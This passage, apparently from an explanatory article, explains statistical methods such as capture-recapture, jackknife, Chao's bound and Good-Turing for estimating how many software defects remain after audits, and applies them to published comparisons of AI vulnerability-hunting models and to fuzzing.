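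Winkler and colleagues object to deliberately pessimistic estimates in general, because a cautious estimate of one quantity can lead to a reckless estimate of another. James Smith, one of the colleagues, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Estimating the false alarm rate with the rule of three implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their own best estimate of the rate implied 5.3%. They recommend being "candid" about everything known instead of choosing a cautious number.

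Salako and Muhammad defend the pessimism. In some of their cases, the worst-case probability of future success is zero despite a long record of mostly successful operation, and they call it misguided to dismiss this as too conservative. The result shows only what the assessor's beliefs and evidence do not rule out. Strigini and Povyakalo add that a full prior can be less cautious than it looks. The uniform prior seems pessimistic because it gives faulty software an expected failure rate of one half, but for that reason a few successful tests make it very optimistic.

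Both sides have a point, because how loose the bound is depends on the auditor's recall. Suppose that an owner gives the code a 50% chance of having no defects and makes no assumption about how many it has otherwise. If recall is 0.8, the worst prior for a clean report puts the other 50% on exactly one defect, because the auditor is more likely to miss a single defect than to miss every one of several. The probability that defects remain is then at most $0.1/0.6$, or 17%, which is a useful result. If recall is 0.05, the same calculation gives 49%. If the owner can't exclude a recall of zero, it gives 50%, the same as before the audit.

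The worst prior depends on the question, so the owner must also choose it separately for each one. For the expected number of missed defects at a recall of 0.05, the worst prior puts the 50% on 25 defects and gives 5.4. Using that prior for the probability that any defects remain would give 22%, whereas the worst prior for that question gives 49%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn about this mistake, which always makes the result too optimistic.

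In this example, the bound is loose mainly because the owner knows little about the auditor. More evidence about the code would tighten it, but a defensible minimum for the auditor's recall would tighten it more. An owner can get that minimum by testing the auditor on known defects.

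## Estimating missed defects from two reviewers

A second reviewer can supply the known defects. Suppose reviewer A reports 50 defects in a program and reviewer B, working separately, also reports 50, of which 25 are on A's list. B found 25 of A's 50 known defects, so B's recall is probably about one half. If B's 50 defects are half of the total, the program contains about 100.

This is the simplest form of *capture-recapture*, which estimates the total number of items from the overlap between incomplete lists of them. The owner doesn't need to know either reviewer's recall beforehand.

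### From the overlap to a total

Let $n_1$ be the number of defects A found, $n_2$ the number B found, and $m$ the number both found. If B finds the same share of A's defects as of all $N$ defects, then

$$\frac{m}{n_1}=\frac{n_2}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*. In the example it gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. The same counts fit in a table with one unknown cell:

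| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 25 | 25 |
| A missed it | 25 | ? |

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) estimates the number of defects both reviewers missed from the *odds ratio between reviewers*. This is the number of defects both found times the number neither found, divided by the number only the first found times the number only the second found. The ratio equals 1 when the reviewers are independent. In that case, if both found the same 25 defects and each found another 25 alone, the estimate of missed defects is 25 × 25 / 25 = 25.

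If the program contains 100 defects and each reviewer independently finds 50, the overlap averages 25 but varies by chance. About 97% of the time it falls between 20 and 30, which gives estimates of the total between 83 and 125.

### Small counts

Few audits find 50 defects. With small counts the Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high, and it has no value at all when the lists don't overlap, because $m$ is then zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

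$$\hat N_C=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

Its estimated variance is

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

Chapman's estimate is right on average if the two lists together have at least as many entries as there are defects ($n_1+n_2\ge N$), as Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues explain in *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap*. With shorter lists, it is too low on average.

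Suppose reviewer A finds six defects and reviewer B finds five, with three found by both, so the owner knows of eight. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 10, and the Chapman estimate is 7 × 6 / 4 − 1 = 9.5. The Chapman estimate has a variance of 3.15 and a standard error of 1.77, so the usual 95% interval, 9.5 ± 1.96 × 1.77, runs from 6.0 to 13.0.

The lower end is impossible, since the owner already knows of eight defects. The upper end is probably too low, because the total can't be below eight but could be far above it. Rivest and Yauck (2023), in *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments*, compare two better intervals. One, which Mauricio Sadinle published in 2009, adds a half to each count and works with the logarithm of the number missed. For this audit it runs from 8 to 32. Rivest and Yauck's own interval starts from a very vague prior for $N$ and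 runs from 8 to 25. They calculated that, for true totals of 20 and 50, both methods give intervals that contain the true total at least 95% of the time at nearly all the levels of recall they tried.

So even on the narrower interval, the two reviewers may have missed anywhere from zero to 17 defects. The interval narrows mainly when the reviewers share more findings, and a long list of findings doesn't make up for a small overlap. In one of Rivest and Yauck's examples, two samples from an ant colony caught 642 different ants but only seven of them twice. The interval for the colony's size runs from about 5,400 to 21,400 ants.

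### From wildlife to software

The method comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later checks how many in a second catch carry the mark. According to Rivest and Yauck, Petersen formulated the probability model in 1889, while Dahl in 1917 and Lincoln in 1930 were the first to propose the estimate. Epidemiologists now apply the method to lists of people, such as patients on two registers.

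Researchers had applied the method to software by 1972, when S. Basin wrote a technical report on estimating error rates (cited by El Emam and Laitenberger). In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs extended it to reviews of requirements and designs, and their 1992 paper estimated the number of faults before anyone had written the code. Nobody knew how many faults those designs contained, so the Bell Labs studies couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

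Two members of that group, Vander Wiel and Votta, then studied what happens when the assumptions fail. In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993), they simulated design reviews in which some faults were easier to find and some reviewers were better at finding them. The standard estimate could perform poorly, but it did well enough if they first sorted the faults into a few classes of similar difficulty and estimated each class separately.

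In *The Undiscovered* (2015), the security researcher Dan Geer proposed using the method to address a question Bruce Schneier had asked the year before, whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but changes almost nothing if it has six thousand, and the money might then be better spent elsewhere. Geer suggested hiring three or more teams to attack the same system independently, or three or more firms to analyse the same code, and comparing their lists. At the time he knew of nobody who had tried this on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

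Geer illustrates the arithmetic with frogs. Someone bands 41 frogs in a pond, and six of the 62 caught a week later have bands. The estimated population is 424 with the Lincoln-Petersen formula and 377 with the Chapman formula, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of formula.

### What must be true of the audit

The estimate rests on five assumptions. The example with 100 defects shows how much each one matters.

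**The code does not change between the reviews.** If the owner fixes A's 50 defects before B starts, B can't find any of them, and the overlap is zero however good both reviewers are. Maintainers of projects such as curl normally fix what one tool reports before the next tool runs. Geer describes another method for this case, *removal-capture*, which assumes that each search finds the same share of the remaining defects. If A finds $n_1$ defects and B then finds $n_2$, the estimated total is $n_1^2/(n_1-n_2)$. If B finds 25 of the 50 remaining defects, the estimate is 2,500 / 25 = 100.

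**The reviewers work independently.** B must be equally likely to find a defect whether or not A found it. This fails if B has read A's report, and may fail if both run on the same model. If the reviewers tend to find and miss the same defects, the estimate is too low. With an odds ratio of 3, both missed three times as many defects as the formula gives.

**Every defect is equally easy to find.** The reviewers may differ in skill, but at least one of them must have the same chance of finding each defect. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 defects are easy, with a 90% chance of being found by each reviewer, and 50 are hard, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer still finds 50 on average, but they now share 41, nearly all of them easy. The estimate falls to 61. Together the reviewers have found 59, so the owner would conclude that two defects remain when there are 41. In the extreme case, both reviewers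 skip the same folder, and the estimate leaves out the defects in it because they cannot appear on either list.

The estimate assumes that the owner correctly identifies which defects both auditors found. This can be difficult because two AI auditors may describe the same defect in very different words. If the owner fails to match five of the 25 shared defects, the overlap drops to 20 and the estimate rises to 125. Counting different defects as the same one lowers the estimate.

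The estimate assumes that every report is real. If each reviewer adds ten false reports and no false report appears on both lists, each list grows from 50 to 60 while the overlap stays at 25, and the estimate rises from 100 to 144.

Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so a believable total is not evidence that the assumptions hold. Data from two reviewers can't test the assumptions either. The reviewers' lists yield three counts (defects found by A only, by B only and by both), and estimating the total number of defects and each reviewer's recall uses all three, leaving no data to check the model's fit.

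### Two clean reports

If both reviewers report nothing, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ are all zero. Lincoln-Petersen then gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Chapman's formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0, and its variance is also zero, so the usual interval runs from zero defects to zero defects. This is the most precise result the method can produce, but it gives no information about how many defects the reviewers missed.

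Two empty lists have no entries in common whether the code contains no defects or a thousand, so the owner learns nothing from the lack of overlap. Rivest and Yauck's formula correctly returns the prior unchanged when all counts are zero. Sadinle's interval runs from 0 to 127, but the upper limit comes entirely from adding 0.5 to the zero counts.

El Emam and Laitenberger simulated a similar case, in which a document has 30 defects and each of two inspectors has a 3% chance of finding any one of them. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate could not be calculated in 971 of 1,000 simulated inspections. Chapman's estimate always could, which is partly why they recommend it for two inspectors, but its median error was −93%, or about two defects instead of 30. They also tested whether the estimate would correctly tell a team when to reinspect the document, which the team should do if the inspectors had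 found less than 57% of the defects. Chapman's estimate led to the right decision only 5% of the time. With a 3% chance of finding each defect, both inspectors would report nothing in about 16% of inspections.

The estimate can mislead when even one reviewer finds nothing. In August, Mythos found nothing in curl, while AISLE said it had reported 28 real defects. For these counts, Chapman's formula gives a total of 28 defects, with none missed and a variance of zero. But the code already contained a high-severity flaw that Anthropic's scanner found three weeks later.

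Two clean reports are still better evidence than one if the owner knows the reviewers' recall from outside the audit. Two independent reviewers, each with a recall of 0.5, have a joint recall of 0.75, which lowers the zero-findings limit from 4.3 defects to 2.2. This calculation does not use the overlap between their findings.

### Counting a wider class of defects

An auditor that finds no vulnerabilities often finds ordinary bugs. Mythos's May scan of curl listed about twenty. If both reviewers report every bug they notice, the owner has two lists that can overlap.

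Suppose that neither reviewer reports a vulnerability, but A reports 20 real bugs and B reports 15, with 10 in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 30 bugs in total. The reviewers have found 25 of them, so their joint recall is 83% and about five bugs remain. A found 10 of B's 15 bugs, which puts A's recall at 67%, and B found 10 of A's 20, which puts B's at 50%.

The owner can draw conclusions about vulnerabilities only by assuming that the reviewers find them as readily as they find other bugs. Under that assumption, if the code had one vulnerability, both reviewers would miss it 17% of the time, and if it had two, both reviewers would miss the pair 3% of the time. The clean reports therefore rule out two or more vulnerabilities at the usual 5% level, which the owner could not conclude without an estimate of recall.

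The assumption is doubtful, though. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's recall was more than twice as high for memory leaks as for use-after-free flaws, so recall measured mostly on leaks would be far too high for use-after-free flaws, which are more dangerous. If each reviewer's recall in the example is half as high for vulnerabilities as for bugs, their joint recall for vulnerabilities is 50% and the limit goes back up to 4.3.

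The owner could instead assume that missed bugs are vulnerabilities as often as bugs in general are. Aitel and Geer (2025) write in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that bugs are abundant but the skill to turn one into a successful attack is relatively rare. In curl's November batch, five of the 41 real defects, or 12%, were vulnerabilities. At that rate, the five missed bugs would include about 0.6 vulnerabilities. But the 25 bugs already reported should then include about three, and the chance of none is only 4%. Either bugs in this program are less often dangerous than those in curl, or some of the 25 are vulnerabilities that the reviewers took for ordinary bugs. Before estimating anything, the owner should have someone look at the 25 again to find out which is true.

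Widening the class to include ordinary bugs also goes against Vander Wiel and Votta's advice to group similar faults. Geer points out that their method needs groups large enough for reviewers to find some of the same faults in each. Vulnerabilities would be the natural group here, but the auditor reported none. Adding ordinary bugs creates an overlap, but it mixes defects that may differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

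The owner can also look for overlap among the candidates that each auditor proposed before filtering. These can include real vulnerabilities that a harness wrongly discarded, like the private-album vulnerability in the photo-sharing service. But most candidates don't survive checking, as in GitHub's scan, and false ones can coincide because two models may suggest the same typical weaknesses for a type of software without finding them in the code. The overlap between raw lists therefore estimates how many suspicions such auditors would raise, not the number of defects. Someone has to check the candidates first, including the discarded ones, and enter only the real vulnerabilities in the detection table. If that check finds any, the owner no longer has two clean reports.

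## Estimating missed defects from three or more reviewers

A third reviewer raises the number of counts from three to seven, because a defect can be on just one list, on exactly two or on all three. If every defect is equally easy to find, the four unknowns are the total number of defects and each reviewer's recall. With three more counts than unknowns, the owner can check whether that model fits, or fit a more realistic one in which some defects are harder to find.

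### Four models of detection

Ecologists sort capture-recapture models by what makes the chance of capture vary, and El Emam and Laitenberger apply the same scheme to inspections. Here, $t$ is the number of reviewers, $D$ the number of different defects they found, $n_i$ the number reviewer $i$ found, and $Q_k$ the number that exactly $k$ reviewers found. $Q_1$ counts the *singletons*, the defects that only one reviewer reported.

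| Model | What varies | What it estimates besides the total | Counts it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | One recall for all reviewers | $D$ and the sum of the $n_i$ |
| Mt | The reviewers | A recall for each reviewer | $D$ and each $n_i$ |
| Mh | The defects | How detection chances differ between defects | $D$ and $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and so on |
| Mth | Both | Each reviewer's skill and the differences between defects | $D$, each $n_i$ and each $Q_k$ |

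The *t* stands for time, because biologists trap on several days and catch more in good weather. The *h* stands for heterogeneity, which here means unequal detectability.

Under Mt, reviewer $i$ has a recall of $n_i/N$, so a defect escapes everyone with probability equal to the product of the terms $1-n_i/N$. The share of defects missed is also $1-D/N$. Setting the two equal gives an equation for $N$:

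$$1-\frac{D}{N}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{n_i}{N}\right)$$

With two reviewers, the solution to the Mt equation is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. M0 uses the same equation but replaces each $n_i$ with the average of the $n_i$. The photo-sharing service contained five defects. Its three reviewers found three, three and one, which made four distinct defects in total. M0 gives an estimate of 4.5 and Mt gives 4.3.

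In Mth, the chance that a reviewer finds a defect is one number for the reviewer multiplied by one for the defect (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*). A hard defect is therefore hard for every reviewer. The model can't represent a defect that one reviewer finds easily and another almost never finds, and this limitation matters when the reviewers are different AI models.

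For software inspections, Briand and colleagues recommend two estimators for Mh, the jackknife and Chao's estimate. Both estimate the number of missed defects without modeling how detectability is distributed.

### The jackknife

Kenneth Burnham and Scott Overton developed this estimator for animal populations in the 1970s. It starts from how much shorter the combined list gets when one reviewer is removed. The list loses only the defects that no one else found, so the average loss across all $t$ reviewers is $Q_1/t$, and the average shortened list has $D-Q_1/t$ defects.

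Suppose the number still missing after $t$ reviewers is about $a/t$ for some constant $a$. Then the full list has $N-a/t$ defects and the shortened one has $N-a/(t-1)$. Multiplying the first by $t$ and the second by $t-1$, then subtracting, cancels $a$ and leaves $N$. With the observed lengths filled in, this is the first-order jackknife:

$$\hat N_{J1}=D+\frac{t-1}{t}\,Q_1$$

The second-order version allows for a further term in $1/t^2$, and to estimate it also leaves out reviewers two at a time:

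$$\hat N_{J2}=D+\frac{2t-3}{t}\,Q_1-\frac{(t-2)^2}{t(t-1)}\,Q_2$$

Higher orders remove more of the bias, but their estimates vary more by chance. El Emam and Laitenberger used a statistical test to choose the order, up to the fifth.

The assumption about $a/t$ is a convenience, and it limits how large the estimate can be. With three reviewers, the first-order formula estimates at most two thirds as many missed defects as were found, and the second-order formula estimates at most as many as were found. If three weak auditors together find 20 of 200 defects, with no overlap, the jackknife estimates a total of at most 40.

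### Chao's estimate and why it is a lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao's estimate, from the 1980s, has no such ceiling. Suppose that every reviewer has the same chance $p$ of finding a given defect, but that $p$ differs between defects. Write $w=(1-p)^t$ for the chance that all $t$ reviewers miss the defect, and $o=p/(1-p)$ for the odds that any one of them finds it. Summing over all the defects gives the expected counts:

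$$Q_0=\sum w,\qquad Q_1=t\sum w\,o,\qquad Q_2=\frac{t(t-1)}{2}\sum w\,o^2$$

$Q_0$ is the number missed, which the owner wants. Among the missed defects, the average odds are $Q_1/(tQ_0)$, and the average of the squared odds is $2Q_2/(t(t-1)Q_0)$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

$$\frac{2Q_2}{t(t-1)\,Q_0}\;\ge\;\frac{Q_1^2}{t^2Q_0^2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Q_0\;\ge\;\frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

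The right-hand side is Chao's estimate of the number missed. It is exact, apart from chance, if all defects are equally detectable. Otherwise it is too low, and it tends to fall further short the more the defects differ in detectability. The formula fails when $Q_2$ is zero, so statisticians then replace $Q_1^2/(2Q_2)$ with $Q_1(Q_1-1)/(2(Q_2+1))$.

The earlier example of 100 defects, of which each reviewer finds the easy half with 90% probability and the hard half with 10%, shows how much this matters. Applied to the average counts, the estimators give these totals:

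| Reviewers | Defects found | M0 | First-order jackknife | Second-order jackknife | Chao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| 10 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 108.6 | 100.0 |

With three reviewers, every estimate is far too low. Most of the defects found exactly twice are easy ones, and they make the overlap look reassuring. The counts do contain a warning, though. M0 predicts that exactly two reviewers would find about 26 of the defects, and the actual figure is 13.5. With ten reviewers, nearly everything found only once or twice comes from the hard half, whose defects are all equally hard, so Chao's bound becomes exact. (The first-order jackknife is also exact here, but only by coincidence.)

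No estimator can turn the lower bound into an upper bound, because adding a thousand defects that no reviewer had any chance of finding would not change any of the expected counts.

### How Chao's estimate can exceed the truth

The derivation assumes that reviewers are independent and equally skilled, and that the defects they report are real. If any of these assumptions fails, the lower bound can be too high.

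Unequal skill among reviewers is the mildest problem. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 defects that the other misses, the other finds 10 that the first misses, and both find another 20. Lincoln-Petersen, which allows reviewers to have different recall, estimates that they both missed 40 × 10 / 20 = 20 defects. Chao's estimate combines the 50 defects found by only one reviewer, regardless of which one, and gives 31.

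The error is much larger when the reviewers are good at different things. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on two known bugs, running each model eight times on the whole file containing each bug. On a bug in the OpenBSD operating system, Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function in all eight runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. On one in FreeBSD, Opus named it in seven runs and Qwen in one. (Most of these runs put some other finding first.)

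Suppose a program has 100 defects, 50 like each of these two, and a model finds a defect if it names the function. One run of each model would together find about 95 of the defects, but both models would find only five or six of the same ones. Chao's estimate of the total would be 457. When one model finds a defect here, the other is more likely to miss it, so the odds ratio between reviewers is well below 1. With three or more reviewers, log-linear models can include a term for this kind of dependence.

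False reports have a similar effect, because reviewers seldom share them. Ecologists who identify animals by their DNA call this the problem of "ghosts". *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a laboratory error creates a record of a nonexistent animal, which nobody ever catches again, so the population looks too large. Each false singleton adds one to $D$ and also raises $Q_1$, which the formula squares.

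### The Echo study

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of three models that had searched the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities, using the same harness and validation process. According to its press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They raised 446 potential findings. Echo then removed duplicates, findings in code that an attacker could not reach, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct issues, according to Mitchell (2026) in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

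With $t=3$, $D=121$, $Q_1=100$ and $Q_2=20$, the formulas give

$$\hat N_{J1}=121+\tfrac{2}{3}\times100=188$$

$$\hat N_{J2}=121+100-\tfrac{1}{6}\times20=218$$

$$\hat N_{Chao}=121+\tfrac{2}{3}\times\frac{100^2}{2\times20}=288$$

M0 needs only $D$ and the total number of detections, which is 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 = 143. It gives 293.

| Estimator | Total | Missed | Share found by the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
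| First-order jackknife | 188 | 67 | 64% |
| Second-order jackknife | 218 | 97 | 56% |
| Chao | 288 | 167 | 42% |
| M0 | 293 | 172 | 41% |

Chao's estimate of the number missed is always the first-order jackknife's estimate multiplied by $Q_1/(2Q_2)$. In the Echo data that ratio is 2.5, so Chao's estimate is 167 and the jackknife's is 67. In the example of easy and hard defects the ratio was one half, so Chao's estimate was half the jackknife's. A large ratio suggests low recall, and the jackknife's ceiling causes the worst underestimates when recall is low and there are only three reviewers. For the Echo counts the ceiling on the first-order total is 202, so the estimated total of 188 is close to the maximum.

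Chance adds to the uncertainty because Chao's estimate depends on only 20 shared findings. The usual 95% interval, calculated by treating the number missed as lognormally distributed, runs from about 213 to 423.

The *detection profile method*, a graphical method that Briand and colleagues took from Wohlin and Runeson, gives an intermediate estimate of 221 for Echo's counts. It ranks the defects by how many reviewers found them and fits a falling exponential curve to those counts. The estimated total is the last rank at which the curve is at least one half. However, nothing about how reviewers work implies that the curve should be exponential.

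Taken at face value, the counts favour the higher estimates. If there are 293 issues and each model finds 16% of them, M0 predicts 100 issues found once, 19 found twice and one found three times, almost exactly what Echo reported. But the issues probably aren't all equally easy to find, as M0 assumes. More likely, the match is close because two errors roughly cancel. Some issues are easier for every model to find, which increases the overlap, while the models have different strengths, which reduces it.

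### How far to trust the Echo figures

Not all of the 121 issues are confirmed defects. Smith (2026), who interviewed Echo researcher Yuval Saggie, reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that the models rated 55 of them high or critical and that Echo tried to exploit every one. Thirteen did not work at all. If those 13 were all singletons, removing them would lower the jackknife estimates to 166 and 192 and Chao's to 234. GLM-5.3, one of the three models, wrote the test exploits for all of them, so the count of 13 depends partly on how well it wrote exploits.

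The filtering also removed seven of the eight raw findings that all three models had flagged. If Echo was wrong to discard those seven, restoring them would raise the jackknife and Chao estimates by seven each, because those formulas count defects found by all three reviewers only as part of $D$. It would lower the M0 estimate from 293 to 229.

Each model ran only once per project, so the study can't distinguish differences between models from variation between runs of the same model. One case looks like a real difference in how the models searched. Only Mythos found a flaw that lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a service using the npm package (a library for JavaScript programs). Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had examined it but was looking for another kind of attack.

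Echo has a commercial interest in the result, because its product, Echo Frontier, runs several models to find vulnerabilities, and the less their findings overlap, the stronger the case for buying it. Outsiders can't yet check the findings, because Echo is still disclosing the flaws to the projects' maintainers and hasn't named the projects. They are the npm package and two Java libraries, and Saggie says Echo chose popular libraries whose purpose is to read untrusted data. He doesn't claim that the exact numbers apply to other kinds of software.

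### Why pooling the projects matters

The press release gives the counts of 100, 20 and one for the three projects combined. Pooling the projects can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on how each model's recall varies between them.

Suppose two reviewers check two projects with 100 defects each. If both have a recall of 0.8 on the first project and 0.2 on the second, each finds 100 defects in total, and 68 of these are found by both. The pooled Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then 147, well below the true 200. If one reviewer's recalls are swapped, only 32 defects are found by both, and the pooled estimate is 313. In both cases, estimating each project separately gives the correct 100 for each.

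Echo's models seem to have followed the second pattern to some degree. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. This pattern would make the pooled estimates too high.

With either jackknife formula, the three separate estimates add up to the pooled one, because the formula only adds and subtracts multiples of the counts. Chao's formula divides the square of the number of singletons by the number of issues found twice, so the sum of the separate estimates is never smaller than the pooled estimate. If each project had five singletons for every issue found twice, the sum would still be 288. If the singletons were split 60, 30 and 10 across the projects and the issues found twice were split 4, 6 and 10, it would be 474.

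A maintainer of one of the three libraries learns little from any of these totals, because the 167 missed issues that Chao's estimate implies could be spread across all three or be mostly in one.

### Overlap among 24 model configurations

A larger study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), avoids the pooling problem by using one codebase, a production program that routes requests to language models. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time. The study ran 24 combinations of model and agent software, each twice. Together, the runs found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities, after merging reports with the same root cause. The best configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs.

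Of the 265, 38 (14%) were found by only one model each, compared with 83% in the Echo study. Most of that difference probably comes from the number of reviewers, since 23 other models could also find any defect that one model found. The harness also chose about 150 files in advance and directed every model to them, which would increase the overlap.

For 24 reviewers, though, 38 singletons is a lot. An average run found about 70 of the 265 vulnerabilities, or 26%. If all were equally detectable, 24 reviewers with that recall would leave fewer than two singletons and miss almost nothing. The first-order jackknife, treating each configuration's two runs as one reviewer, instead estimates a total of 265 + 23/24 × 38 ≈ 301 vulnerabilities, including 36 that the models missed.

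This can be partly checked. Counting ordinary bugs as well, the 24 configurations found 776 defects, 219 of them singletons, so the jackknife estimates that they missed 210. The study's reviewed collection contains another 65 confirmed defects that none of these 48 runs reported. If all defects were equally easy to detect, the runs should have missed almost none. The 65 include only missed defects that somebody later found, so they don't contradict the estimate of 210.

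There may be so many singletons partly because each model is good at different classes of defect, as Galea Curmi and Wilde observed. But some defects are hard for all of them. *QuiLL* (2025) tested older models on published vulnerabilities and found several that nearly every model detected and explained correctly, and others that none did.

### Three clean reports, or nearly

When all three reviewers report nothing, both jackknife formulas and the corrected version of Chao's formula estimate a total of zero defects, as Chapman's formula does when two reviewers report nothing.

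A single defect found by only one of three reviewers hardly improves the estimate. The first-order jackknife gives a total of 1.7 defects, the second-order gives 2, and Chao's corrected formula gives 1, which implies that none were missed. Yet this result is quite likely when the reviewers are poor. If the code contains ten defects and each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding any one of them, the three will find nothing 21% of the time and exactly one defect between them 36% of the time. So in more than half of such audits, the owner would estimate a total of about two defects at most, when the code has ten.

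## What repeated runs of the same auditor show

An owner with only one auditor can run it repeatedly on the same code. Language models generate text partly at random, so the agent may follow different leads each time and report different findings. Each run then gets its own column in the detection table, as a separate reviewer would.

Repetition helps only with defects that the auditor misses by chance. If the auditor has a 30% chance of finding a defect on each run, at least one of ten independent runs will find it 97% of the time. If something in the model, the instructions or the harness prevents the auditor from ever finding the defect, all ten runs will miss it.

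### The chance that the next finding is new

Suppose an auditor's runs have produced 50 findings, counting repeats, and five defects have each come up only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next finding is a new defect is the number of defects found only once divided by the number of findings, here 5/50, or 10%. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

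To see why it works, let $p_i$ be the probability that any one finding is defect $i$. After $n$ findings, the next one is new if it is a defect that none of them reported, which has probability

$$U=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

A defect is a singleton if it appears at one of the $n$ positions and at none of the other $n-1$, so the expected number of singletons is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

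$$\frac{E[Q_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, so the estimate is too high on average, but by less than $1/n$. The estimate assumes that findings are independent and have fixed probabilities, but it assumes nothing about how many defects exist or how much their probabilities differ. An owner who shows each run the earlier findings and asks for something else can't use it, because every finding would then be a singleton and the estimate would always be 100%.

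### Software testing as species discovery

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing by treating each input as a caught animal and the input's path through the program's code as the animal's species.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths were singletons, meaning that only one input had taken each of them. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours there were 95 singletons among 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had fallen to 8 in ten million. An input that crashed the program would also count as taking a new path, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

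Böhme found that the time since the last new path, which AFL displays, is a very unreliable way to tell whether a search will find anything more. Estimates based on it could change by four orders of magnitude within seconds.

If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would set a 95% limit on crashes of 3 in 63.6 million after 12 hours, about 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. Good-Turing is more useful as a measure of how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to trigger.

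Böhme notes that both limits apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Both limits also assume fixed probabilities, but AFL's probabilities change as it builds new inputs from those that reached new code. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, a related formula predicted that the share of statements reached would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

An AI auditor can return many findings from one run, so the number of singletons divided by the number of runs gives the expected number of new findings in the next run, which can exceed one and so isn't a probability. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address the same problem in fuzzing, where one input can reach a thousand new pieces of code. They estimate the probability that the next input reaches anything new by dividing the number of inputs that contributed at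 least one singleton by the total number of inputs. On real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's.

### A small chance can hide many defects

Many defects can remain even when the chance of a new finding is low. If the chance is 1%, the auditor may have missed one defect with a 1% chance of being the next finding, or a thousand with a 0.001% chance each. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) attributes this argument to Anne Chao, whose formula gives only a lower bound for the same reason.

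Liyanage and colleagues also examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. The amount of code reached levelled off for only one program. They tried seven estimators of the total amount of code a fuzzer could reach, including Chao's and the jackknife, and all of them predicted "false peaks", totals that the fuzzers later exceeded.

For some decisions, the chance of encountering a defect matters more than the number of defects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply Good-Turing to beta testing. If testers encounter defects a total of $n$ times, and $s$ defects are encountered only once, then $s/n$ is an upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect that no tester did.

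The upper bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, 25 encounters gave an average bound of 29.3%, while the true probability averaged 27.7%. But the bound was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of the simulated samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. A developer who wants a dependable limit has to add a margin for sampling error, as the paper suggests.

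Calculating the bound also requires a record of every encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash reports. A public list like curl's has one entry per defect, no matter how many people encountered it, so every defect would count as a singleton and the bound would be 100%.

Fixing a defect can invalidate the bound. Suppose all 100 testers hit the same crash on the sign-in screen. There are no singletons, so the bound is zero. Once the developers fix the crash, users can reach the rest of the program and may encounter any number of defects there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore treat the bound as applying only to the software in its current state.

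The number of findings that appear exactly once across repeated audits can be used to estimate only the chance that the same auditor's next finding will be new, because an AI auditor's findings are not a sample of what users encounter or of what attackers would find.

### Fixing the defects between passes

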